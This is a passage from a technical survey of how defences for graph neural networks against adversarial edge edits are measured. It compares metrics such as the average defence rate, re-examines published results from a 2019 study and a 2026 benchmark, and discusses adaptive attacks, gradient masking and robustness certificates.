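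where $A'_i$ is the graph after the attack on node $i$. A lower value is better. The ACD can detect damage that stops short of a wrong prediction, which the ADR misses. But it also rewards a classifier for being less confident. If an attack moves a node from −0.6 to 0.2, the change is 0.8. For a classifier whose differences are all half as large, the same attack moves the node from −0.3 to 0.1, a change of only 0.4, and the node is misclassified either way. This matters for the smoothing loss, which lowers confidence on purpose.

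The two measures can rank defences differently. Against FGA on Cora, the combined defence Ensemble had an ADR of 34.43%, compared with 12.37% for smoothing distillation. But smoothing distillation had the better ACD, at −0.072 compared with 0.082 for Ensemble.

The negative values are odd because, taken literally, they mean that the attack made the GCN more confident in the correct classes. All 12 results on Polblogs are negative, some as low as −0.7. The published figures may be the differences after the attack, not the changes. I would rely on the ADR where the two disagree.

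**Damage prevention ratio.** *Adversarial Robustness of Similarity-Based Link Prediction* (2019) introduced this measure for a defender who can protect a limited number of edges from deletion. It compares the defender's loss without an attack ($L_0$), with an attack but no defence ($L_A$), and with both ($L_D$):

$$\operatorname{DPR} = \frac{L_A - L_D}{L_A - L_0}$$

If the loss is the number of misclassified targets and all of them were classified correctly before the attack, $L_0$ is zero and the DPR equals the ADR. Unlike the ADR, the DPR works with any loss and accounts for errors that were there before the attack. It can exceed 100% if the loss with the defence is lower than the loss without an attack.

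Jin, Zhu and colleagues calculate **robustness merit** by subtracting the accuracy of a plain GCN after an attack from the accuracy of their own method after the same attack. The survey that reversed the ADR also changed this measure, subtracting accuracy before the attack from accuracy after it. That version compares a classifier with itself and is negative whenever the attack lowers accuracy. Sun and colleagues keep the original definition.

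**Attack deterioration.** This is the share of its accuracy that a classifier loses:

$$\operatorname{AD} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after the attack}}{\text{accuracy before the attack}}$$

Jin, Zhu and colleagues calculate the reduction in attack success only on nodes close enough to an edited edge for the edit to affect them. They warn that the reduction is comparable only between networks that draw on nodes up to the same distance away. Their network for Cora draws on nodes up to six edges away, while a two-layer GCN draws on nodes up to two edges away. The same edits can therefore affect many more nodes in their network, including distant ones on which the effect may be slight.

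The results for GJDNet show how much the choice of measure matters. The next table is based on GJDNet's accuracy before and after Min-Max changed 25% of the edges. Attack deterioration is calculated over all test nodes, and the error rate is used as the loss in the DPR.

| | Cora | Texas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCN, accuracy before → after | 83.3% → 73.9% | 46.4% → 41.6% |
| GJDNet, accuracy before → after | 85.6% → 77.7% | 66.7% → 60.5% |
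| Robustness merit | 3.8 points | 18.9 points |
| Damage prevention ratio | 40% | about 390% |
| Attack deterioration, GCN | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| Attack deterioration, GJDNet | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Relative reduction in deterioration | 18% | about 10% |

GJDNet scores far better on Texas than on Cora in both robustness merit and the DPR. Most of this difference comes from its accuracy before the attack, which was 20 points higher than the GCN's on Texas. The relative reduction in deterioration excludes this initial advantage, and by that measure GJDNet scores better on Cora than on Texas.

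That last row is also the closest to an ADR. If an attack never corrects a wrong prediction, attack deterioration equals the success rate on correctly classified nodes, and the relative reduction equals the ADR with separate node sets. Published accuracies can therefore give a rough ADR for a global attack when individual predictions aren't available. Like the ADR, this estimate applies only to the budget tested.

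## Published reductions from 2019 and 2026

A new average defence rate (ADR) score is hard to judge without published scores to compare it with. Chen and colleagues published the first ADR scores in 2019. The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues doesn't use the ADR, but readers can calculate it from the reported attack success rates with and without defences. In both studies, a defence that scores well against one attack can score close to zero against another, and some scores in the benchmark are far below zero.

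### The 2019 results

Chen and colleagues used 1,248 test nodes in Polblogs, 2,174 in Cora and 2,652 in Citeseer. The attacker used either FGA or Nettack to change one link per target. The table gives the ADR in percent for each of their defences and for random edge dropping.

| Graph | Attack | Smoothing loss | Smoothing distillation | Global-AT | Target-AT | Ensemble | Edge dropping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
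| Polblogs | FGA | 25.38 | 20.71 | 24.89 | 62.41 | 23.15 | 0.00 |
| Polblogs | Nettack | 28.93 | 17.36 | 24.15 | 22.39 | 28.99 | 1.45 |
| Cora | FGA | 31.07 | 12.37 | 28.59 | 76.26 | 34.43 | −0.52 |
| Cora | Nettack | 20.51 | 18.62 | 21.84 | 12.87 | 22.05 | 3.47 |
| Citeseer | FGA | 31.68 | 6.84 | 31.22 | 72.31 | 25.49 | −2.90 |
| Citeseer | Nettack | 5.72 | 4.29 | 5.27 | 4.45 | 6.36 | 1.96 |

Target-AT, which protects one chosen class, prevents about three quarters of FGA's successes on Cora but only about an eighth of Nettack's. On Citeseer it scores 72.31% against FGA and 4.45% against Nettack. One possible reason is that FGA follows the GCN's gradients and Nettack doesn't, so a defence that only distorts the gradients would stop FGA but do little against Nettack. Another is that Chen and colleagues may have used FGA to choose the training edits. But Global-AT chooses its edits in the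 same way, and its scores against the two attacks on Cora differ by only 7 points.

No defence scores above 6.4% against Nettack on Citeseer. Chen and colleagues don't state how many nodes they attacked. If they attacked every test node that the GCN classified correctly, and those were 70% of the test nodes, there would be about 1,860 targets. At Nettack's average success rate, the unpaired 95% interval for Ensemble's 6.36% would then run from about 0 to 12%. The differences between the defences in that row are too small to rank them.

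Combining three methods in Ensemble adds little. If the smoothing loss, smoothing distillation and Global-AT worked independently on Cora, each preventing its own share of the FGA attacks that the others let through, the combined score would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.311)(1 - 0.124)(1 - 0.286) \approx 57\%$$

The actual score is 34%, so the three methods probably protect many of the same nodes. The smoothing loss alone has a higher average score over both attacks than Ensemble on Polblogs (27.16% versus 26.07%) and Citeseer (18.70% versus 15.92%).

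### Checking the summary against the table

Target-AT and Ensemble take the top two places in only one of the six rows, Cora with FGA, although Chen and colleagues write that these defences "outperform other defense strategies in all of the cases".

Against Nettack, Target-AT ranks fourth of six on Polblogs and Citeseer and fifth on Cora, where it beats only edge dropping. Ensemble ranks first against Nettack on all three datasets, but against FGA it ranks fourth on Polblogs and Citeseer, behind Target-AT, the smoothing loss and Global-AT. The claim also covers the average confidence difference, on which Ensemble ranks fifth of six even against FGA on Cora.

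The paper also makes the weaker claim that Ensemble is the best defence in most cases if Target-AT is left out. This is correct for four of the six rows, but in the three Nettack rows Ensemble leads the next defence by only 0.06, 0.21 and 0.64 percentage points.

### What the missing success rates leave open

The paper gives undefended success rates only as averages over the three graphs, so an individual score can't be converted into percentage points. Ensemble's 6.36% on Citeseer would be a reduction of 1.3 points if Nettack's undefended rate there was 20%, and 5.1 points if it was 80%.

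Nettack's average of 49.18% hardly narrows down the undefended rate for each graph. The three rates add up to 147.54%, so any one of them could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. A column listing them would have removed the uncertainty.

### Scores on community detection

Chen and colleagues also calculated ADRs for community detection, which divides a graph into groups without using labels. They used two small networks, one of 105 political books linked by shared customers and one of 62 dolphins. They attacked a GCN, with or without a defence, to generate altered graphs, and then ran three community detection methods on those graphs.

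| Network | Attack | Smoothing loss | Global-AT | Target-AT | Ensemble | Edge dropping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Books | FGA | 47.16 | 34.32 | 62.87 | 67.47 | 4.49 |
| Books | Nettack | 50.40 | 23.51 | 58.85 | 50.56 | −0.20 |
| Dolphins | FGA | 38.79 | 33.21 | 58.30 | 58.47 | 7.47 |
| Dolphins | Nettack | 48.06 | 29.97 | 62.46 | 49.93 | 4.17 |

These scores are averages over the three community detection methods. Most are much higher than the scores for node classification, and Target-AT now does well against Nettack too. But they measure something different, because these methods have no defence of their own. A high score means that the edits produced by attacking a defended GCN did less harm to them. An attacker could avoid this reduction by computing the edits on an undefended GCN.

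The results for one of the methods, Louvain, also seem to contain a copying error. Its scores against Nettack are the same to two decimals on both networks for five of the six defences, although one test set has 80 nodes and the other 42.

### GNNGuard's scores in the 2026 benchmark

GNNGuard, which gives dissimilar neighbours less weight, was the most effective defence on the benchmark's homophilous graphs. On Cora, with one edge changed after training, Nettack's success rate was 29.60% against the undefended GCN and 6.80% against GNNGuard:

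$$\operatorname{ADR} = \frac{29.60 - 6.80}{29.60} \approx 77\%$$

The next table repeats the calculation for all three homophilous graphs and for L1D-RND, the simple baseline attack.

| Graph | Attack | GCN (%) | GNNGuard (%) | ADR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | Nettack | 29.60 | 6.80 | 77% |
| Cora | L1D-RND | 13.20 | 6.27 | 53% |
| Citeseer | Nettack | 28.13 | 4.67 | 83% |
| Citeseer | L1D-RND | 15.20 | 4.67 | 69% |
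| PubMed | Nettack | 33.73 | 2.93 | 91% |
| PubMed | L1D-RND | 10.93 | 6.53 | 40% |

The other five attacks give scores between 68% and 93%, so L1D-RND produces the lowest score on every graph. On Cora and Citeseer, this is because L1D-RND succeeds less often than Nettack without a defence, while the two succeed about equally often against GNNGuard. On PubMed, L1D-RND is the stronger attack against GNNGuard, with more than twice Nettack's success rate.

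The difference on Cora is probably not due to chance. Each rate comes from 750 attempts, and the unpaired 95% intervals for the ADR are 69% to 83% under Nettack and 34% to 66% under L1D-RND. The true intervals are wider, because the benchmark attacks some nodes in several runs. The ADR also depends on the budget. With five edges on Cora, Nettack's success rate is 63.73% against the GCN and 25.07% against GNNGuard, and the ADR falls from 77% to 61%.

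The benchmark picks the targets separately for each model, which may inflate GNNGuard's scores, and the published rates aren't enough to correct for this. The undefended GCN is also only an approximate baseline for defences such as GRAND and RUNG, which replace much of the GCN rather than just adding to it.

### Defences that score below zero

The table shows results for eight of the nine defences in the benchmark's appendix, tested on Cora with one edge changed after training. The last two columns are for an attacker who knows which of the seven attacks works best against each model and uses that one.

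| Defence | Nettack (%) | ADR | L1D-RND (%) | ADR | Best attack (%) | ADR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (GCN) | 29.60 | – | 13.20 | – | 32.13 | – |
| GNNGuard | 6.80 | 77% | 6.27 | 53% | 8.40 | 74% |
| GRAND | 12.67 | 57% | 34.13 | −159% | 34.13 | −6% |
| RUNG | 19.20 | 35% | 22.80 | −73% | 22.80 | 29% |
| GCORN | 22.53 | 24% | 28.53 | −116% | 28.53 | 11% |
| NoisyGNN | 23.33 | 21% | 28.40 | −115% | 28.40 | 12% |
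| ElasticGNN | 23.47 | 21% | 12.67 | 4% | 24.67 | 23% |
| Jaccard filtering | 23.47 | 21% | 12.00 | 9% | 24.80 | 23% |
| RGCN | 28.40 | 4% | 15.60 | −18% | 32.40 | −1% |

GCORN keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, NoisyGNN adds random noise during training, and ElasticGNN smooths values over the graph while allowing large differences across a few edges.

All eight defences have a positive score against Nettack, but five have a negative score against L1D-RND. GRAND is the most extreme case. It has the second-highest score against Nettack, after GNNGuard, but L1D-RND succeeds against it more than two and a half times as often as against the undefended GCN. Its score against L1D-RND is even lower on Citeseer (−199%) and PubMed (−204%). On Cora, an attacker who can choose between the attacks succeeds slightly more often against GRAND than against the undefended GCN.

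The ninth defence, GARNET, rebuilds the graph from its strongest spectral patterns and then prunes it. On PubMed it scores 48% against Nettack and −73% against L1D-RND.

Differences between the GCN's targets and GRAND's can't explain all of GRAND's higher attack success rate. With two edges, L1D-RND succeeds on 22.53% of targets for the GCN and 63.47% for GRAND, a gap of about 41 points. The two groups of targets that the benchmark selects by margin make up 40% of the total. Even if the attack succeeded on all of these for GRAND and none for the GCN, they would account for only 40 points of the gap.

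Ngo and colleagues found that a version of L1D-RND that only adds edges to high-degree nodes was often stronger than the full attack. This may explain why GRAND is so vulnerable, since its repeated propagation steps let a single edge to a high-degree node bring in information from a large part of the graph.

Some negative scores are small enough to be due to chance. On PubMed, all six published attacks succeed slightly more often against RGCN than against the GCN. The largest difference is for Nettack, whose success rate rises from 33.73% against the GCN to 36.00% against RGCN, an ADR of −7%. With 253 and 270 successes respectively, the unpaired interval for this ADR runs from about −23% to 7%.

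FGA and PGD probably failed to run properly against NoisyGNN on PubMed. Their success rates are exactly 0.00% at every budget, with no variation between runs, which would give an ADR of 100%. The other five attacks succeed between 18% and 31% of the time with one edge.

### The benchmark's own averages

Ngo and colleagues also average Nettack's success rate over the undefended models and over the defended ones, on the three homophilous graphs. It falls from 49.1% to 32.2% for evasion attacks and from 53.6% to 23.56% for poisoning attacks. As reductions, these are

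$$\frac{49.1 - 32.2}{49.1} \approx 34\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{53.6 - 23.56}{53.6} \approx 56\%$$

From these averages they conclude that poisoning is generally easier to defend against than evasion. However, the two poisoning figures appear to come from different budgets. The undefended rate of 53.6% is an average over budgets of one to five edges. In the detailed results, Nettack's average against the defended models is close to 23.56% only when it changes one edge. At that budget the undefended rate is 32.48%, so the reduction is about 29% rather than the apparent 56%.

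GNNGuard's results don't support the conclusion either. With one edge, its ADR against Nettack is almost the same for poisoning as for evasion on Cora and Citeseer, and 4 points lower for poisoning on PubMed.

These averages compare nine defended models with four undefended ones, three of which are not GCNs, so even with matching budgets they are not a score for any particular defence. Averaging the defended models also hides the difference between GNNGuard, which prevents most of Nettack's successes, and RGCN, which prevents almost none.

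### Scores on heterophilous graphs

On Squirrel, with one edge changed, RUNG lowers FGA's success rate from 62.40% to 1.87% for evasion, an ADR of 97%. For poisoning, the rate falls from 63.87% to 20.53%, an ADR of 68%.

The score is very different for Nettack in the poisoning test, where its success rate rises from 2.80% to 6.53%, an ADR of −133%. But the increase is only from 21 to 49 successes in 750 attempts, and retraining alone may account for much of it.

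GNNGuard's results on Squirrel are harder to explain. Four of the seven attacks have the same success rate, 35.73%, at every budget from one edge to five. Nettack's rate is also constant, at 18.80%. With one edge, its rate against the undefended GCN is only 1.87%, which gives an ADR of −907%. If the attacker's edits caused these errors, the rates should rise with more edits. Because they don't, the errors seem to have some other cause, and the ADR has little meaning here.

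### How much the attack and the graph matter

For some defences, the score depends far more on the attack than on the graph. Target-AT's scores against FGA differ by 14 points between graphs, but its scores against Nettack are 40 to 68 points lower than those against FGA. GNNGuard's score against Nettack also varies by 14 points between the homophilous graphs, but on PubMed alone its scores range from 40% against L1D-RND to 93% against PGD.

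For other defences, the choice of graph affects the score as much as the choice of attack, or more. Ensemble's score against Nettack is 29% on Polblogs and 6% on Citeseer, a difference of 23 points, while changing the attack on any one graph changes its score by at most 19 points. A result on one graph is therefore no more reliable a guide to other graphs than a result with one attack is to other attacks.

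Comparisons between the two studies are weaker still. When Nettack changes one edge in Cora, GNNGuard scores 77% in the benchmark, and Ensemble scores 22% in the 2019 study. GNNGuard may well be the better defence, but the test conditions differed, and Chen and colleagues don't state whether they retrained the GCN after each attack. The benchmark includes none of their defences. It leaves out adversarial training because that method needs a clean graph, which the defender may not have in a poisoning attack.

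## Testing the worst case: adaptive attacks and certificates

Most of the benchmark scores discussed so far come from transfer attacks, so they measure performance against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. An attacker who does know about it can use an adaptive attack, which is designed for that defence and computed against it. Attacks can only show that a classifier fails, so ruling out failure within a given budget takes a proof, called a certificate.

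### How a transfer attack can overstate a defence

A transfer attack picks the edges that do the most harm to a plain GCN, whether or not the defence will delete them. Suppose the one-neighbour target from the worked example now has a Jaccard filter. The transfer attack connects the target to a node with a score of −1 that shares no words with it, and the filter deletes the edge. An attacker who knows about the filter looks for the most harmful node that shares at least one word with the target. If that node has a score of −0.8 and ends up with degree 3, the output is

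$$0.067 + 0.163 - \frac{0.8}{3} \approx -0.04$$

and the attack succeeds. The attacker has given up a little of the damage in exchange for getting past the filter.

An adaptive attack can lower the ADR substantially. Suppose the transfer attack succeeds on 120 of 200 targets without the filter and on 30 with it, which gives an ADR of 75%. If an adaptive attack succeeds on 108 of the 200 targets with the filter in place, the ADR falls to 10%.

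### Gradient masking

A defence can also do well against an attack that uses the defended model's gradients if those gradients don help the attacker find harmful edits. This is called gradient masking, and the harmful edits still exist. Chen and colleagues state gradient masking as an aim of their two smoothing methods, which they expect to shrink the gradients available to an attacker.

Defensive distillation for images, which resembles their smoothing distillation, failed for this reason. It trains the network at a high softmax temperature and runs it at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10, the earlier class scores of 6, 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of only 0.45, so training enlarges the scores, perhaps to 60, 20 and 0, to reach 0.98. At a temperature of 1, the second class then has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of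 the first class rounds to exactly 1, so the gradient of the loss becomes 0.

Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in 2017 by computing gradients from the class scores instead of the probabilities. The scores still respond to changes in the image, and the attack worked as well on distilled networks as on ordinary ones.

How far smoothing distillation shares this weakness depends on the weights in its loss. The ordinary loss dominates with the printed weights, so the scores are unlikely to stretch much, but they could stretch a lot if the weights were swapped.

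The smoothing cross-entropy loss may make part of the gradient larger. The gradient of $-\ln Z_{t,y_t}$ with respect to the score of the true class has size $1 - Z_{t,y_t}$. This is 0.02 for a GCN with 98% confidence, but 0.46 for one with the 54% confidence that this loss favours on Cora. The loss could still reduce the full gradient by making the scores less sensitive to edges.

Three checks can reveal masking:

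- Compute the attack on an undefended GCN and transfer it. If it does better than the same attack computed on the defended classifier, the defence's gradients are misleading.
- Run an attack that needs no gradients.
- Raise the budget until the attacker can replace a target's whole neighbourhood. If the success rate stays low, the attack is probably stuck, unless the classifier hardly uses the edges.

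Target-AT's 2019 scores, much higher against FGA than against Nettack, fit this pattern but don't prove that masking caused it.

### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that research on graphs has repeated a mistake from image classification, where one study broke seven of nine defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven, usually the most cited in each category: Jaccard filtering, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN, GRAND, GNNGuard, RGCN and Soft-Median-GDC.

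They tested each defence on Cora ML and Citeseer, with targeted and global attacks, for both evasion and poisoning. Their adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average compared with transfer attacks, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The 40% is a drop in an area-based measure that combines results over many attack budgets, not a 40-point drop in accuracy.

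Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others made no meaningful difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in certain settings. GCN-SVD did worst, with accuracy below 24% on Cora ML after a global attack changed only 2% of the edges.

In *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) later tested each of the classifiers on the altered graphs from this study. The table gives their results for global evasion attacks on Cora, using the same kind of measure. A score of 0 means the classifier did no better than a model that ignores the edges, and 1 would mean perfect accuracy throughout.

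| Classifier | Attack computed on a plain GCN | Attack adapted to the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| GNNGuard | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| GRAND | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Jaccard filtering | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| GCN-SVD | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| RGCN | 0.34 | 0.31 |

GNNGuard looks like the best defence under the transfer attack, but its lead over the GCN shrinks from 0.12 to 0.03 under the adaptive attack. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC lose very little of theirs. A transfer attack therefore overstates some defences more than others, and can rank them in the wrong order.

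These findings don't directly cover the 2019 defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues left out robust training, the category in which they place the journal version of Chen and colleagues' work.

### Building an adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend six steps:

1. **Understand the defence.** Find out whether it filters edges, changes the training or changes how the network combines neighbours.
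2. **Look for obvious weaknesses.** Transfer edits from similar models and try an attack without gradients. For targeted attacks, the most effective method overall was a greedy search that tries every single flip and keeps the most harmful one.
3. **Attack with gradients.** Start with a fast method such as FGA and move on to PGD. For poisoning, take gradients through the training process.
4. **Repair the gradients.** Replace or remove any component that blocks them, but only while searching for edits. The final test must use the complete defence.
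5. **Choose a suitable loss.** A higher loss should mean a more successful attack.
6. **Tune the attack.** Vary the step size, the number of steps and the optimiser.

The fourth step was decisive for GCN-SVD. The gradients of a low-rank approximation are unstable, so the attack used a substitute:

$$\operatorname{LRA}(A + \delta A) \;\approx\; \operatorname{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W(A)$$

Here $\delta A$ contains the attacker's edits, $\operatorname{LRA}$ is the low-rank approximation and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The weights $W(A)$ estimate how well each possible edge fits the strongest patterns in the graph, and so how much of it will survive the approximation. Entezari and colleagues had tested GCN-SVD against their own adaptive attack, which did less damage even though it could use fractional edge weights that no real attacker could produce.

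The fifth step matters most in global attacks, because an attacker can keep increasing cross-entropy by targeting nodes that are already misclassified. In a two-class problem, lowering the probability of a node's true class from 0.1 to 0.001 adds 4.6 to the loss without changing the prediction, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the prediction but adds only 0.4. With a loss based on the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, the increases are about 0.02 and 0.77, so the attack uses its budget on nodes whose predictions it can still change.

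The first working attack on Jaccard filtering took about half an hour, and the first on GCN-SVD took three days. Attacking Pro-GNN required using several copies of the model with different random seeds, leaving out the slow low-rank penalty during the search, and starting from edits that had already worked on a GCN.

A first test that takes less work is to run a new defence on the altered graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues published. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust in the worst case. Passing proves much less, since GCN-SVD would have passed part of the test if the collection hadn't included the graphs made to attack it.

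### The ADR under the strongest attack

Taking the strongest attack found for each model gives a worst-case version of the ADR:

$$\operatorname{ADR}_{\text{worst}} = 1 - \frac{\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_D} \operatorname{ASR}_D(a)}{\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_0} \operatorname{ASR}_0(a)}$$

where $\mathcal{A}_D$ and $\mathcal{A}_0$ are the sets of attacks on the defended and undefended classifiers. The GCN deserves the same effort as the defence, including an attack that uses its own weights and gradients. A weak attack on the baseline would make the defence look worse than it is.

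Each set should also include the attacks designed for other models. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the most damaging evasion attack on the plain GCN was designed for RGCN, and the most damaging one on Jaccard filtering was designed for GNNGuard. The sets should also include results from smaller budgets, because an attacker doesn't have to use the whole budget. On OGB-arXiv, for example, PR-BCD's success rate against the GCN was 40.67% with four edges and 39.33% with five.

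A targeted attacker with full knowledge can go further and pick the best attack for each node. The evaluator then counts a target as lost if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose two attacks on 200 targets give these results:

| | First attack | Second attack | Either attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successes without the defence | 120 | 90 | 130 |
| Successes with the defence | 60 | 50 | 85 |
| ADR | 50% | 44% | 35% |

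The defence stops many attacks of each kind, but often on different nodes, so an attacker who can use both kinds can avoid much of its protection. In a poisoning test, each extra attack also means retraining the model, which can flip a target's prediction by chance. The evaluator should retrain on the unedited graph just as many times as a control, or count only attacks that succeed across several seeds.

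### The case for testing with ordinary attacks

Ngo and colleagues leave fully adaptive attacks out of their benchmark because, they argue, neither the attacker nor the defender knows in practice which model or strategy the other is using. They also compare PR-BCD computed on a fixed surrogate with PR-BCD computed on the defended classifier, and describe the differences as marginal. The table shows the success rates, in percent, for evasion attacks on Cora.

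| Defence | Version of PR-BCD | 1 edge | 2 edges | 3 edges | 4 edges | 5 edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ElasticGNN | fixed | 24.7 | 32.0 | 41.6 | 44.8 | 50.4 |
| ElasticGNN | adaptive | 24.8 | 30.7 | 37.9 | 45.5 | 50.1 |
| RGCN | fixed | 32.4 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| RGCN | adaptive | 27.7 | 49.3 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 62.9 |

(One caption in the benchmark swaps the two labels. The main text makes clear which is which.)

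The adaptive version did worse than the fixed one against RGCN at every budget, by almost 9 points with two edges. An attacker who knows the defence can still run the fixed attack, so the adaptive version was not the worst case. Misleading gradients may be one reason. The choice of attack also affects the score. With one edge, PR-BCD succeeds on 32.13% of targets against the undefended GCN, so the ADR for RGCN is 14% with the adaptive version and −1% with the fixed one.

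Small differences between two versions of one attack therefore don't show that adaptive testing is unnecessary. The comparison also covers only two defences and omits GNNGuard, the best in the benchmark on homophilous graphs.

The argument about what attackers know is stronger. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that transfer attacks matter for security, since a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data. But many defences are published, and an attacker who doesn't know which one is in use could prepare for several.

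### Does adapting weaken an attack?

Li and colleagues make a different objection. They hypothesize, but have not proved, that the most damaging edges also differ most from genuine ones, so an attacker who avoids detection has to settle for less harmful edges.

Their own defence, GOOD-AT, puts the idea into practice:

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph.
2. Attack it several times with PGD.
3. For each altered graph, train a small neural network to distinguish the attacker's edges from the original ones.
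4. At test time, delete every edge that any of these detectors flags, and run the GCN on the rest.

The evaluation includes two adaptive attacks. The first runs PGD as usual, discards any edge that the detectors would flag, and draws others until it has used up the budget. The second adds the detectors' output to the loss as a penalty. The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora.

| Classifier and attack | 3% of edges changed | 9% | 15% |
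| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN, ordinary PGD | 78.3 | 72.2 | 66.4 |
| GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | 84.3 | 82.7 | 81.6 |
| GOOD-AT, discarding flagged edges | 82.6 | 79.4 | 76.5 |
| GOOD-AT, penalty in the loss | 82.9 | 80.5 | 78.6 |

At the largest budget, adapting the attack cuts GOOD-AT's lead over the GCN from 15.2 points to 10.2. Most of the lead remains, which supports the hypothesis for these two attacks. But the first attack optimises its edits without using the detectors, and checks the edits against them only at the end. A search restricted to unflagged edges from the start could well do more damage. Carlini and Wagner circumvented ten methods for detecting adversarial images, which is another reason for caution.

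GOOD-AT's detectors also train on the clean graph, including the edges of the test nodes, so they may partly memorise which edges are genuine. Li and colleagues report that GOOD-AT also outperformed other defences with the test nodes removed during training.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in poisoning. Nearly all of Metattack's edits touch a training node, so a defender can avoid most of them by training on test nodes with guessed labels. To get around this defence, they spread the edits evenly over the graph. With 20% of the edges changed, a plain GCN's accuracy was 66.8% under the modified attack, compared with 60.3% under the original. The modified attack was therefore weaker against the plain GCN, but the defence should be judged by how much the attack harms the defended classifier.

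Adapting an attack to a defence doesn't always weaken it against an undefended model. In the poisoning tests on Cora, the GCN scored lower on the area-based measure against the attack designed for Pro-GNN (0.11) than against the one designed for the GCN itself (0.15). But the attack designed for GCN-SVD did little harm to any other model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks on earlier defences often transfer well, so the trade-off may apply mainly to detectors that learn from a wide range of hostile edges.

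### The adaptive test of RGDM

Wang and colleagues tested RGDM, the defence that adds generated nodes to the graph, against adaptive attacks. Their attacker knows how RGDM works and which classifier it supports (SG-GSR). The attacker uses Metattack to edit the final graph, including edges to the generated nodes, and can make up to 25% as many edits as the original graph has edges. A second version of the attack also computes gradients through RGDM's edge-selection step.

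The next table gives SG-GSR's percentage accuracy without RGDM and then with it. The last column is a rough ADR based on each classifier's relative loss of accuracy with RGDM.

| Graph | Clean | Attack on the final graph | Attack through edge selection | Approximate ADR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 85.5 / 85.9 | 74.8 / 77.8 | 74.5 / 76.9 | 19% |
| Citeseer | 75.8 / 76.6 | 69.5 / 73.4 | 69.2 / 72.4 | 37% |
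| Polblogs | 95.9 / 96.1 | 84.7 / 87.6 | 84.4 / 86.6 | 18% |
| PubMed | 87.7 / 90.3 | 84.9 / 87.2 | 84.6 / 86.3 | −25% |

RGDM improves accuracy under attack on all four graphs, but on PubMed the improvement comes from its higher clean accuracy. There, it loses slightly more accuracy under attack than SG-GSR alone. That difference is small compared with the standard deviations of more than 2 points that Wang and colleagues report for the first version.

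The gains from RGDM are larger under the adaptive attacks than under Metattack. On Cora, the gain is 1.3 points under Metattack and 3.0 under the first adaptive version. This is unusual, since an attack designed to defeat RGDM should shrink its gain. It suggests that the adaptation weakened SG-GSR more than RGDM, and that a stronger attack on RGDM may exist.

In the second version, the accuracy of SG-GSR on its own falls by exactly 0.3 points on every graph. This is also odd, because the edge selection step belongs to RGDM, so taking gradients through it shouldn't affect SG-GSR without RGDM.

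The attacker also acts after RGDM has generated its nodes, so the test doesn't cover edits designed to corrupt the generator while it learns, and the attack doesn't use gradients through the whole generation process. Wang and colleagues say the results don't guarantee robustness against arbitrary adaptive attacks. They still tested their defence more seriously than most, and the positive results on three graphs are better evidence than a transfer attack would have provided.

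A transfer attack is a reasonable model of an attacker who doesn't know the defence, as long as the evaluator also runs simple baselines such as L1D-RND. However, it can't show that a defence is robust in general. Reporting the ADR for transfer attacks next to $\operatorname{ADR}_{\text{worst}}$ would show how much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing the defence. If a comparison of defences includes only one of these figures, the worst-case ADR is the better choice, because attackers can learn how a published defence works.

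### Why a measured ADR is not a bound

Even the strongest attack found may miss edits that would work. Let $r_0$ and $r_D$ be the true vulnerable shares, meaning the shares of targets that some permitted edit would flip on the undefended and the defended classifier. The measured success rates can only be equal to these shares or lower. But the ADR depends on the ratio of the two, so the measured score can be wrong in either direction:

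| | Undefended | Defended | ADR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured | 60% | 20% | 67% |
| True, if the attack on the defence was weak | 60% | 50% | 17% |
| True, if the attack on the baseline was weak | 90% | 20% | 78% |

The first kind of error is probably more common, because researchers have spent years improving attacks on the plain GCN, while a new defence may have been tested against only a few. Better attacks on both models reduce the possible error but can't rule it out.

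### Certificates

A certificate gives a limit from the other side. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) provides certificates for changes to node features. If a node has one, no change in the permitted set can alter its prediction. The same idea works for edges. The defender looks for a number $L_t$ that the classification margin of target $t$ can't fall below:

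$$\min_{A' \in \mathcal{B}(A)} M_t(A') \;\geq\; L_t$$

where $\mathcal{B}(A)$ contains every graph the attacker could produce within the budget. If $L_t$ is positive, the target is safe. Checking every graph would take far too long, so the method computes a bound that is easier to find but may be too pessimistic. A target without a certificate may therefore still be robust. As Jin and colleagues point out, a defender can also use such bounds in training to increase the number of certified nodes.

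*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019), by Bojchevski and Günnemann, introduced the first certificates for graph neural networks against changes to edges. The certificates support budgets for each node and for the whole graph. The paper's robust training method increased the number of certified nodes and improved accuracy. The certificates cover networks that propagate information with personalised PageRank, but not the standard GCN.

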